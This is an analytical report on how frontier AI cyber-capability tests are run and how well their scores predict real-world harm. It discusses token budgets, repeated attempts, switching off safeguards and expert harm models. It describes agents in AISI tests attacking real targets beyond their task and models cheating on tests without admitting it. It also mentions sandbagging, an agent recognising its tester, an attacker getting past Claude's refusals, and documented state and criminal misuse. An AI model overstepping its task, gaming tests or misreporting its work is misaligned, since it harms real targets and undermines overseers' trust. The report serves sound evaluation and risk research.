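A token limit lowers scores most on long tasks. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a person would need, and a task that takes a person an hour takes an agent millions of tokens. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, one recent model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

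The token limit also makes progress look slower. Among models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens, enough to shorten a doubling time of five months to about three. Estimates at the higher limit are less certain, though. In May 2026, the longest task in the suite took an expert 12 hours, so a time horizon of 14 hours is partly an extrapolation.

No model AISI had tested by mid-2026 completed The Last Ones, the 32-step company network, with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a limit of 2.5 million would make it useless for testing which models can finish. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports that three of five models were still improving on this range at 100 million tokens, and that all ten models tested on AISI's puzzles were still improving at 50 million. When puzzles are compared with ranges, a model may look surprisingly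 good on the range partly because it had 40 times as many tokens there.

A test result is more relevant to attackers whose budget is close to the one used in the test. The most useful report therefore gives success rates across a range of budgets, so that readers can find the rate for the attacker they are worried about.

### One attempt or sixteen?

A measure called pass-at-16 counts a task as solved if any of 16 independent attempts works. A model that succeeds on 10% of single attempts would score 81% on this measure.

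The higher figure is more relevant to an attacker who can fail without consequences, such as someone practising on their own copy of a program, and the lower figure to an attacker who gets only one chance. Many attackers are somewhere in between. If, for example, there is a 50% chance after each failed attempt that the defenders notice and lock the attacker out for good, the chance of succeeding within 16 attempts falls from 81% to 18%.

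We also can't calculate a pass-at-16 score from an average success rate over many tasks. A model that averages 10% might have a 10% chance on every task, which would give it a pass-at-16 score of about 81%. Or it might always solve one task in ten and never solve the others, and then its score would stay at 10% however often it tried. Testers need to publish results for each task to show which is closer to the truth.

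Extra attempts also use extra tokens, so an attacker with a fixed budget has to choose between one long attempt and several short ones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compared these approaches on five tests outside cybersecurity. Splitting the budget into ten attempts raised average success from 66% to 72% on command-line tasks and from 42% to 61% on difficult exam questions. Newer models generally gained less from splitting. On The Last Ones, splitting 100 million tokens into ten attempts would have been worse than making one long attempt, because 10 million tokens was never enough to finish.

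### What can ten attempts show?

AISI usually runs a model on a range ten times, so luck can affect the score a lot. If a model finishes 3 of 10 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were below 7%, the model would have less than a 2.5% chance of finishing three or more attempts, and if it were above 65%, the model would have less than a 2.5% chance of finishing three or fewer.

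The same calculation gives these intervals for some of the range results, with a larger imaginary test for comparison:

| Result | Example | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | Claude Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones | 0–31% |
| 3 of 10 | GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones | 7–65% |
| 6 of 10 | Newer Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones | 26–88% |
| 12 of 12 | GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | 74–100% |
| 30 of 100 | Imaginary model | 21–40% |

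A model that fails all ten attempts could still have a success rate of 20 or 30%, which would be alarming if an attacker could keep trying.

More attempts would narrow the intervals but cost more. AISI has released a tool that can reduce the cost by stopping tests once their results are precise or stable.

These intervals cover only chance variation between runs on the same network, not how the model would do on a different one. AISI handles the equivalent problem in its time-horizon estimates by repeatedly resampling both the tasks and the runs, then checking how much the estimate changes. That doesn't work with only two or three ranges.

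### Why testers switch off safeguards

Testers often evaluate a model with its safety filters switched off, which Anthropic describes as standard for cyber evaluations. If a filter blocks an attempt, the tester learns that the filter works but not whether the model could have carried out the attack. A developer needs to know what a model can do before deciding how strong its safeguards should be.

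Safeguards can also fail. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method for getting past the safeguards of even the best-defended systems. A test without safeguards shows what an attacker might gain if the safeguards failed, or if someone stole the model and ran it without them.

The score describes the model's potential ability rather than what a member of the public could do with an ordinary account. The gap between the two is much smaller for an open-weight model.

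Repeating the test with the safeguards back on wouldn't show what the public could do either, because the model might refuse every task as the tester had worded it, while a determined attacker would try other wordings. The tester would also need people to try to get past the safeguards, and the result would depend on how skilled and patient they were.

### AISI's July 2026 incident

On 28 July 2026, AISI discovered that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had been comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real targets. AISI's investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

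Nine of the 10 runs came from the 43 that used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and the other came from the 35 that used GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are a poor guide to how often the models would behave this way elsewhere, because some runs influenced others and the conditions were unusual. AISI had switched off the developers' filters and given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and acknowledges that it didn't reconsider soon enough as models improved.

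Some of the runs also had faulty task instructions, which led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it couldn't solve the range without going beyond the task. AISI thinks a seemingly impossible task can push a model towards breaking the rules, but this can't be the whole explanation, because agents with correct instructions sometimes broke them too.

Faulty instructions also make the runs less useful as tests of hacking ability, because if a model fails after being told something false about the task, the tester can't tell whether it lacked the skill. Mistakes can also make a test easier, as when a misconfiguration gave models extra access in Zero Energy. Testers therefore need to check the conditions a model actually faced. AISI has added checks that each task is correctly described and that a model can solve it by the intended route.

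AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) reports that AISI could resume most of its evaluations after tightening controls on internet access, adding monitoring during runs and changing how it designs tests. Internet access now needs a specific justification. The models had no internet access in Zero Energy, whose results AISI published in December.

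### The cost to realism

Real attackers can look things up and download tools, so a model may do worse in an offline test than it would when an attacker uses it. Restricting internet access also makes it harder to compare models over time, because a new model tested offline could score the same as an older one tested online and still be better at hacking.

Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) describes a debate over whether to run cyber tests online, which grew after several incidents, including the intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, argues that measuring a model's abilities requires conditions "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario". He and others suggest that some models may need controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet. Irregular has already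 experienced the danger, because its own misconfigurations had let models reach the internet during tests.

Lahav is right that realism matters, but testers can supply much of what a model needs from the internet without a live connection. They could put copies of common tools and reference material inside the range, and add simulated websites if the attack needs them, though this would leave out anything they hadn't thought to copy. To find out how much the restriction matters, they could run the same models on a harmless task with and without the copied material. If the scores barely changed, there would be little reason to take the risk of a live connection.

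### Gaming the score and recognising the test

A model can also raise its score by cheating, for example by probing the test software for the answer. The Decoder reports that AISI detected attempts to cheat in its cyber tests at rates ranging from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. None of the models had been prompted to cheat, and stronger models didn't consistently cheat more.

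Many of these attempts may have failed. AISI says that, to its knowledge, cheating hasn't raised any score it has published, but it warns that its automated monitor may miss some cases. Asking the models whether they cheated isn't a reliable check, because they didn't consistently admit to cheating and often described it as allowed.

Some kinds of cheating on a test are better evidence of misuse risk than others. Finding a published solution to a puzzle wouldn't help a model attack a real company, because nobody has published instructions for breaking into that company. Breaking into a system that the test put off limits may take real hacking skill, and a criminal wouldn't care about the rules. If a tester counts such a run as a failure, the score could underestimate the model's hacking ability.

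A model that recognises it is being tested could score higher or lower than it otherwise would. It may keep looking for a way in because it expects one to exist, or be more willing to attack because it thinks nobody will be hurt. It could also deliberately do badly (sandbagging), for instance to avoid restrictions on its use.

Agents can find clues about where they are. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its isolated test environments had identified the institute by name, despite measures meant to prevent this. The experiment did not show whether recognising the tester changes how well an agent performs. In the July incident, AISI found mixed evidence about whether the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. A tester could measure the effect of signs of a test by giving a model the same task with obvious signs and with as few as possible, then comparing the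 success rates over enough attempts to rule out luck.

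## Can test scores be converted into estimates of harm?

Even a test that meets all of these conditions and accurately measures a model's hacking ability doesn't measure how attackers behave or how much damage they do. Lukošiūtė and Swanda object that researchers often present success on a cyber test as direct evidence of risk. Other researchers have tried to link scores to harm, mostly by asking experts what a given score would mean for attackers.

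### An ability that attackers don't use

Lukošiūtė and Swanda support their objection with a precedent from image recognition. Researchers showed in 2013 that tiny, calculated changes to a picture could make software misidentify it. The 2013 paper has more than 18,000 citations, and later researchers demonstrated versions that might fool self-driving cars. Yet there is a "striking absence" of documented cases in which attackers used the method to cause harm. People who want to fool a camera tend to use simpler methods, such as wearing a mask.

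Lukošiūtė and Swanda judge how much harm a particular use of a model would do by considering who adopts the model, whether it makes a new kind of attack possible, and whether it lets unskilled people attempt attacks that used to be beyond them. They applied their method to chatbots that act as an attacker's technical assistant. The models complied with most of the realistic requests and were moderately accurate, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk to be only moderate because this kind of help gives attackers a limited advantage.

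That verdict is more useful than an accuracy score, but it is still qualitative. Converting it into a number of attacks or a sum of money requires estimating quantities that no capability test measures.

### What five puzzles meant to the experts

Murray and colleagues, at the AI risk organisation SaferAI, made an early attempt at this conversion in a pilot study published in March 2025. They considered only one step of a hypothetical attack by a criminal group on a large American company, the creation and deployment of malicious software. Professional forecasters had estimated that the group would have a 25% chance of succeeding at this step without AI. Experts then looked at five Cybench puzzles in order of difficulty. For each one, they estimated the group's chance of success with help from a model that could solve that puzzle but nothing harder. They had 15 minutes per puzzle, including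 five minutes of discussion.

The published estimate rose to 30 to 35% for models of the time, and to 40 to 65% for a model that saturates Cybench. These figures come from few people. Murray and colleagues invited 20 experts, and 11 accepted. Two of the 11 couldn't attend, two left after the first hour, and the researchers excluded two more who had misunderstood the question, leaving five experts for the three hardest puzzles.

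The experts worked in two groups, which reached very different conclusions. These are the averages of their final estimates:

| Fastest human solution | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

For the hardest puzzle, the five individual estimates were 70%, 70%, 75%, 38% and 38%. All of them fall outside the published range of 40 to 65%, so the range mostly reflects a compromise between the three high estimates and the two low ones.

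Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills and would gain a lot from a model that could solve such difficult puzzles. Group B thought that puzzles are isolated problems, while real malware has to handle many connected ones, and that few criminals know how to get the best results from a model.

Discussion brought the estimates within each group closer together. One expert in Group B lowered an estimate for the easiest puzzle from 75% to 30%. Another wrote that the discussion had shown the need to think less about a puzzle's difficulty and more about whether it resembled a real network. The five estimates therefore provide less evidence than five independent estimates would. Some participants also felt pushed to raise their estimate with each new puzzle because the puzzles kept getting harder.

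Lukošiūtė and Swanda were among the participants. Murray and colleagues concluded that building more capture-the-flag challenges wouldn't help, because the experts disagreed about what solving one implies for a real attack.

### From one step to a yearly cost

In December 2025, SaferAI published a much larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, by Murray, Quarks and colleagues, including Swanda and Omer Nevo of Irregular. The study estimated the yearly economic damage from nine kinds of attack, with and without AI.

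Each scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack. The scenarios range from an amateur tricking a small business into paying a false invoice to a leading state's top hackers stealing designs from a defence contractor. In two of them, state hackers sabotage an American electricity company. One is a regional company with about 500,000 customers, and the other has 7 to 9 million. Comparing the two might show whether AI helps attackers move on to larger, better-defended targets.

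For each scenario, the calculation is

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 50 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected harm is $10 million a year. If AI raises each of these four factors by 30%, the expected harm almost triples, to about $28.6 million, because the increases multiply, as would errors in estimating the factors.

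The chance of success is itself a product. Murray and colleagues divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods under 14 aims, such as getting into a network or moving between its machines. They then estimated the chance of each step, given that the attacker had completed the previous one and had a model with benchmark result B:

p(success) = p(s₁ | B) × p(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × p(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B)

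If an attack requires six independent steps, each with a 70% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds 12% of the time. Raising one step to 100% increases this to 17%, while raising all six to 80% increases it to 26%. A model that helps a little with every step can therefore make an attack more likely to succeed than a model that makes a single step certain.

In this calculation, a step either succeeds or fails, and any failure ends the attack. The calculation leaves out harm from partly completed attacks, although graded ranges could provide some evidence about them.

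### Turning a benchmark result into B

Murray and colleagues searched more than 20 benchmarks for ones that were realistic, had tasks of graded difficulty and were still too hard for current models. They chose Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench asks a model to find, exploit or repair real flaws from bug bounty programmes, in which organisations pay people for reporting weaknesses. Neither benchmark tests persuasion, so the experts had to use hacking scores to judge steps such as negotiating a ransom, and many found this difficult.

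The experts needed to know the hardest task a model could do, but benchmarks usually report the share of tasks it solved. Converting one into the other required rough approximations. BountyBench has no record of how long its tasks take people, so Murray and colleagues used a language model to rank 47 tasks by difficulty. The best AI agent they knew of had solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, and those ranks add up to 113. They treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, because the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105 and including the 15th would take the total past 113. The agent had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder tasks.

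They acknowledge that this is imperfect. Experts who estimated the effect of "current" AI were therefore judging a simplified, hypothetical system whose strengths differ from those of real AI.

### Nine human experts and five simulated ones

Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine took part. They covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. For every factor, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts then discussed their answers and gave a second set. With ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, each expert made 50 estimates per round. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a later post from SaferAI, one scenario costs $10,000 and takes eight weeks.

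The experts discussed much of what Lukošiūtė and Swanda had found missing from capability tests. Some argued that the hardest part of joining a ransomware gang isn't technical, since one gang had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin from new partners. Others noted that whether a victim pays may depend on company policy. A Cybench score is almost irrelevant to both points, so the experts had to rely on their general knowledge of crime.

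For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 generate the estimates while playing five security experts with different backgrounds. A human expert checked the results for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, where both kinds of estimate exist, the generated probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but the generated estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded, so the human estimates implied much larger increases in total harm than the generated ones, sometimes more than ten times as large.

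A simulation then combined the estimates by repeatedly picking one expert at random, drawing a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplying the values together. The resulting spread of possible yearly losses reflects how unsure the experts were and how much they disagreed, but it can't correct for a mistake they all shared.

### What the infrastructure estimates show

Expected harm was higher with late-2025 AI than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, including both attacks on electricity companies. It was higher still with a hypothetical AI that had mastered both benchmarks.

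In its explanations for the larger electricity company, Claude consistently said that existing AI couldn't give meaningful help with sophisticated exploits, but that an AI that had saturated the benchmarks probably could. The evidence that attackers would move on to bigger targets was mixed. As AI improved, the number of attackers targeting large companies grew relative to the number targeting small ones, but the number of successful attacks grew less for large companies than for small ones.

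In the espionage scenario and in ransomware attacks on large companies, expected harm fell when attackers got the AI of late 2025. Claude, not a panel of human experts, estimated the effect of AI in these two scenarios. Murray and colleagues attribute the fall partly to a belief that the tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to how Claude handled rare, extreme values. Many baseline estimates allowed for such values, while Claude often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges. If 99 attacks in 100 cost $1 million and the other costs $1 billion, the average is about $11 million, but an estimator who ignores the rare case will put it at $1 million. The same distortion could have made the increases in other scenarios too small.

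The number of attackers is especially hard to estimate when they are governments. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, from the research organisation GovAI, concludes that the most capable states may already be able to do $100 billion of damage to the grid, but that the prospect of retaliation seems to deter them outside active conflict. If so, it is unclear how much more often such attacks would happen if AI made them easier. GovAI thinks attacks that do $10 billion of damage are a more useful basis than $100 billion attacks for deciding when a model needs extra safeguards.

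Murray and colleagues warn against basing decisions on their exact numbers, and describe the results as illustrations rather than forecasts. For infrastructure, that warning should apply to the direction of the smaller effects as well as to their size.

### Has anyone checked the "saturated" estimates?

When Murray and colleagues chose Cybench, models still had a lot of room to improve on it. Epoch AI found that by April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had almost no room left to improve. The "saturated" estimates were about a hypothetical future AI, but they now describe something much closer to existing models, so later events can in principle test them.

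The pilot's estimate of 40 to 65% was conditional only on Cybench performance, and AI models have now met that condition. The December estimates also assume an AI that can solve BountyBench's hardest tasks, and SaferAI found that estimated harm depended much more on BountyBench scores than on Cybench scores. Results on other tests of real software flaws make it plausible that the best models can solve those tasks, but Cybench's saturation doesn't show that they can.

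Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the estimates with what has happened since. In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI said it hadn't yet checked its calculations against real incidents, called this an essential step, and invited people with incident data to help.

Comparing the prediction with ransomware losses in 2026 wouldn't be enough to show whether the experts were right about AI's effect. Murray and colleagues assumed that every attacker in a scenario had unrestricted access to the AI and used it fully, and that defences stayed the same. But developers restricted some of the strongest models, and defenders have been using AI to find and fix flaws. Losses could rise less than predicted because the experts were wrong or because these assumptions failed, and even a rise as large as predicted might have nothing to do with AI. The pilot's estimate is even harder to check,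 because criminals don't report their failed attempts to write malicious software.

Estimates of harm are hardest to check when attacks are rare. Suppose that, without AI, a successful attack on a large electricity company would happen about once every 20 years, and that AI triples the rate. The chance of a year with no such attack would fall only from 95% to 86%. Because a year without an attack is likely either way, it would be very weak evidence about whether an estimate that AI triples the rate was right.

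The estimates may also go out of date before anyone can check them. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which Axios quotes, warned that AI now takes only months to saturate tests that were meant to stay difficult for years. If getting expert estimates for one scenario takes eight weeks, the benchmark may lose much of its usefulness soon after the experts finish.

### Looking for the expensive stages

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework starts with real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks instead of test scores. Its researchers analysed records of these attempts from Google's threat intelligence group and the security firm Mandiant. They use the framework to identify which stages of an attack take the most resources and to assess whether AI reduces the resources needed.

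For example, suppose an attack takes 100 hours, with five spent writing messages and 70 finding a way in. An AI that halves the writing time saves the attacker 2.5 hours, while one that halves the search saves 35. AI could therefore improve dramatically on a test of message writing, and we could still learn almost nothing from the result about the total effort an attack takes. This may be what happened with phishing.

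SaferAI also looked for bottlenecks, but defined them as the steps where attackers most often fail. In the ransomware scenario, attackers without AI failed more often at gaining higher permissions on a machine than at moving to other machines. With the AI of late 2025, they failed more often at moving to other machines. The two definitions can pick out different steps, since some steps are slow but reliable and others are quick but often fail. Cost is probably the better guide to how many attacks criminals will attempt, and the failure rate to how many will succeed.

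DeepMind's approach helps testers choose which skills to test, and it needs fewer guesses than a full estimate of harm. But it doesn't show how many more attacks would follow if one stage became easier. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, has the same limitation. It advises developers to start from the most severe outcomes and to state what skills, tools and resources each kind of attacker would need.

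### Networks that take in new evidence

A January 2026 proposal uses Bayesian networks to set the thresholds at which a developer should act. A Bayesian network is a diagram that uses arrows and probabilities to show how uncertain quantities depend on one another. SaferAI also used these networks, but mainly to calculate the chance of a successful attack from a benchmark result. The January proposal puts more emphasis on combining different kinds of evidence and revising the estimate as new evidence arrives. It criticises existing thresholds for relying on benchmarks or narrow scenarios with little connection to real events.

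A small example shows how the updating works. Before a test, suppose there is a 20% chance that a model could take over a typical company's network. A model with that ability would pass a certain cyber range 90% of the time, and one without it would pass 30% of the time. If the model passes, the probability that it has the ability becomes

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 43%

If models without the ability would pass 60% of the time, perhaps because the range has a planted path, the chance that a model that passes has the ability is only 27%. The calculation is valid with either 30% or 60%, but that rate will have to come from expert judgement until testers can compare range results with results on real networks.

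Thresholds based on harm also need a reliable estimate of current harm. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* discusses whether an increase in cybercrime of, for instance, 10% should trigger safeguards. If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, a 10% increase is $50 billion. Nobody could detect that increase if estimates of the current total differ by $200 billion.

### Asking about the damage directly

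A commenter on SaferAI's post argued that experts would estimate harm better if researchers described the AI to them and asked how much damage to expect. The commenter said that multiplying separate factors misses how they affect each other. For example, attackers make more attempts when attacks become profitable, and companies spend more on defence as their losses grow. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that each expert may imagine a different scenario when answering a broad one. It agreed that its calculations were too static and said it hadn't compared the two approaches.

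The commenter was right that agreement on narrow questions can be misleading, because experts might agree about every step and still think the organisers left out the most important influence on the total. Asking directly about the total avoids that problem but makes it harder to find out why two experts disagree.

GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* reports a 2025 survey of security experts and forecasters about worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one computer to another. GovAI asked them to assume that AI had enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop elite exploits. Under that assumption, their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

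The survey assumes that a quarter of these attackers have the ability, so it doesn't need to interpret a benchmark. Anyone applying the forecast would still have to decide which test results show that this assumption holds. The date makes the forecast easier to check than SaferAI's, but a year without such a worm would show that the experts were wrong only if the ability had become widespread.

### Do these methods validate the benchmarks?

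These methods record expert opinion about benchmarks without testing whether it is correct. In SaferAI's calculations, harm rises with Cybench scores because experts, or a language model playing experts, said it would, so citing the results as evidence that Cybench predicts harm would be circular. The same goes for BountyBench's apparently stronger link to harm. The experts may be right that its tasks are more realistic, but Murray and colleagues note that the BountyBench tasks in their study may also have covered a wider range of difficulty.

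Recorded opinion is still useful because other people can see exactly which assumptions to challenge. SaferAI compares its work to a 1975 study of accidents at American nuclear reactors. The regulator partly rejected that study in 1979, but the study had correctly drawn attention to the danger of seemingly minor faults, and such faults led to the Three Mile Island accident that year. Reactor risk is somewhat easier to estimate than cyber risk, however, because engineers can record how often a pump or valve fails, and these parts don't adapt to new safeguards as attackers do.

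Researchers could replace some of the opinion with measurements. The pilot's two groups predicted success rates of 72% and 38% for the same step with the same AI. If 50 people with the skills of a typical criminal group used that AI to attempt the step in an isolated laboratory, the results would show which prediction was closer. Researchers can't run a realistic trial of a state's best hackers attacking an electricity company, so the infrastructure estimates would be among the last to be based on measurements.

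## What do events on live systems say about the tests?

Evidence from outside simulations comes from security tests authorised by a system's owner, attacks by criminals and spies, accidents during AI evaluations, and counts of software flaws. Authorised tests can show whether a model's skills carry over to systems that weren't built as puzzles. Only attacks can show whether people misuse those skills, but investigators usually know much less about an attack than about an authorised test.

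### Agents and professionals on a university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful comparison. Ten security professionals and several AI agents looked for flaws in a university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines and were in daily use. Each professional had up to ten hours. A valid flaw earned points for its severity and for how technically difficult it was to find and exploit.

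ARTEMIS, the agent program that Lin and colleagues built for the study, directs a changing team of smaller agents. Its better version found nine valid flaws and beat nine of the ten professionals. It ranked second on severity alone and third on difficulty alone, so its overall rank doesn't depend much on how the study combined the two scores.

Lin and colleagues also list Cybench scores, which allow a rare comparison between performance on puzzles and performance on a live network. CyAgent is the simple agent program that came with Cybench.

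| Program | Model | Cybench | Score on the live network | Valid flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | Several, mainly Claude | – | 95.2 | 9 |
| ARTEMIS | GPT-5 | 48.6% | 53.2 | 6 |
| Codex | GPT-5 | – | 38.6 | 4 |
| CyAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 23.6 | 4 |
| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 45.9% | 19.4 | 4 |

GPT-5 solved about one more Cybench puzzle with ARTEMIS than with CyAgent, but its score on the live network nearly tripled. One reason is that ARTEMIS could work for longer. Codex stopped within 20 minutes and CyAgent within two hours, while ARTEMIS kept notes, summarised its progress and could work for 16 hours, though the study counted only the first ten. A model has little chance to benefit from any of this on a short puzzle. GPT-5's Cybench score would therefore have been a poor guide to what it could do on this network, because the result depended so much on the software around it.

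The ranking of the models changed too. In CyAgent, GPT-5 was 11 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 on Cybench but slightly behind it on the network. There were very few runs, so the reversal could easily be luck. The gap between the two ARTEMIS versions is much larger, and Lin and colleagues attribute it to Claude Sonnet 4 knowing more about security than GPT-5. But the better version also had five different models taking turns as supervisor and cost $944 to run, against $291 for the other, and the study can't separate these explanations.

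ARTEMIS missed some flaws that the professionals found. When Lin and colleagues gave the GPT-5 version hints about four of them, it found each one at least once, so it had the technical skill but had not identified where to use it. ARTEMIS also struggled with anything that required clicking through a graphical interface, so it missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found. But it broke into an old server that the professionals gave up on because their web browsers would not load its page.

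The university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. The study is therefore good evidence that agents can find real weaknesses in a large, ordinary network, but it doesn't show that they could have done so with defenders trying to stop them.

### A weakness in AISI's own cloud

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a similar exercise on AISI's own systems. Over two weeks, AISI staff used several models to look for weaknesses in the cloud platform its researchers use. They worked on a staging copy, which had the same defences as the live version but contained no real data. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach information researchers shouldn't be able to see.

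One model found a five-step way to do this using less than £150 worth of tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000 worth. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the problem. Nobody had planted the problem, and it was in a cloud system. Zero Energy did not include any cloud systems.

The £150 doesn't include staff time, which could be considerable. When models only read the platform's source code, they reported many "high" or "critical" flaws, but a lot of these were minor or impossible to exploit. Experienced engineers had to sort through the reports, and this seemingly easy method took the most human time.

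In the same exercise, a basic commercial alerting system flagged nothing that the autonomous agents did. A more advanced one flagged some of their more aggressive behaviour, such as repeated attempts to take on other users' permissions. AISI doesn't report whether anyone would have reacted in time. It also doesn't name the model that found the five-step route, so outsiders can't compare this success with the model's test scores.

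### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

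Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, which included mapping networks, finding and exploiting weaknesses, and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and decided when to move from reconnaissance to attack, whether to use stolen passwords, and which data to take. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

These figures describe how the group divided the work, not uplift. If an intrusion used to take 100 hours of human work and now takes 15, the same staff can attempt more than six times as many. But a well-resourced state group might have broken into the same few organisations without AI, and Anthropic can't know how many it would have breached. Claude also sometimes made things up, reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as an important discovery, so people had to check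 its results.

Anthropic doesn't say which model the group used. The best Claude models available before the discovery were Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, which solved between 35% and 38% of Cybench's puzzles in the results Lin and colleagues list. No model finished The Last Ones until seven months later. A tester who concluded from such results that these models were too weak to be useful in serious attacks would have been wrong.

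The scores may still have been accurate. They measured what a model could do alone, but the spies made the most important decisions themselves and had built their own software to coordinate many copies of Claude. The spies could also accept failure against most of their targets.

### Misuse in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These are four of the main hacking cases:

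| Attackers | What the AI did | What people did | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian state spies | Built and repaired tools, ran much of the phishing, organised stolen data | Directed intrusions and adjusted the AI's instructions | More than 20 organisations targeted, and mail stolen from at least eight |
| Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal extortion group | Nearly all the work in one large theft | Set general goals | Login tokens from more than 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours |
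| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Searched for unknown software flaws around the clock | Built the system and took part in some intrusions | About 50 organisations targeted, and more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month |
| One French-speaking activist | Helped write attack tools and managed other agents | Ran the campaign alone | About 140,000 records, including people's political opinions |

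The activist's campaign is probably the best evidence of uplift. One person attacked political parties, media organisations and their suppliers on a scale that Anthropic thinks would have required several skilled people a year earlier. Even in this case, nobody knows what the same person could have done without AI.

All the hacking cases involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models, which score much higher on cyber tests. This is probably because access to them was restricted. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations, and it released Fable 5 only in June 2026, with safeguards that restrict cyber tasks. These models also had less time to be misused during the period the report covers. If the safeguards worked, we can't tell from the report how much damage the models would have done without them.

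Anthropic doesn't give the model's version number for most of the cases, so those cases can't be matched to test scores. "Opus" could mean a model from 2025 or one from the summer of 2026, and these score very differently on difficult tests.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and it says they aren't typical of misuse. In a broader analysis, it examined 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the highest-risk attackers now stand out for how well they coordinate AI to carry out an operation, rather than for their technical skill. In the ARTEMIS study, the same model performed very differently on a live network depending on the program that ran it, which suggests why coordination could matter so much. Attackers can also build programs that no tester has tried.

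### How independent were the models?

*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the American think tank CSIS, argues that autonomous AI attacks remain "largely aspirational". It considers the 2025 espionage campaign an exception, and points instead to an attacker who broke into nine Mexican government agencies between late 2025 and early 2026. The attacker used Claude Code and ChatGPT to work much faster across hundreds of servers, but directed every stage. Claude refused to help at first, but within 40 minutes the attacker had got past the refusals and was using it on live systems.

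By contrast, Anthropic's later report found that AI directly carried out or coordinated most of the operations it describes. Timing explains part of the disagreement, because CSIS was writing in the spring of 2026 and several of Anthropic's cases continued into the summer. The two accounts also differ in emphasis, though in both, people choose the victims and AI does a large share of the technical work. For the tests, it matters less whether this counts as autonomous than which parts people still do. A range that requires a model to complete every step alone is harder than what most of these attackers needed a model to do.

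CSIS also cites the security firm CrowdStrike's finding that attacks by AI-enabled adversaries rose 89% between 2024 and 2025. That number would rise if existing attackers adopted AI, even if AI caused no additional attacks. Suppose ten groups each carry out 100 attacks a year. If two of them use AI in the first year and four in the second, attacks by AI-enabled groups double from 200 to 400, while the total stays at 1,000.

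### Power, water and other industrial systems

The best-documented attempt to use AI against an industrial system was part of the Mexican campaign. In January 2026, the attacker got into the office network of the Monterrey area's water and drainage utility. The industrial security firm Dragos examined more than 350 files recovered from the operation and describes them in *AI in the Breach*.

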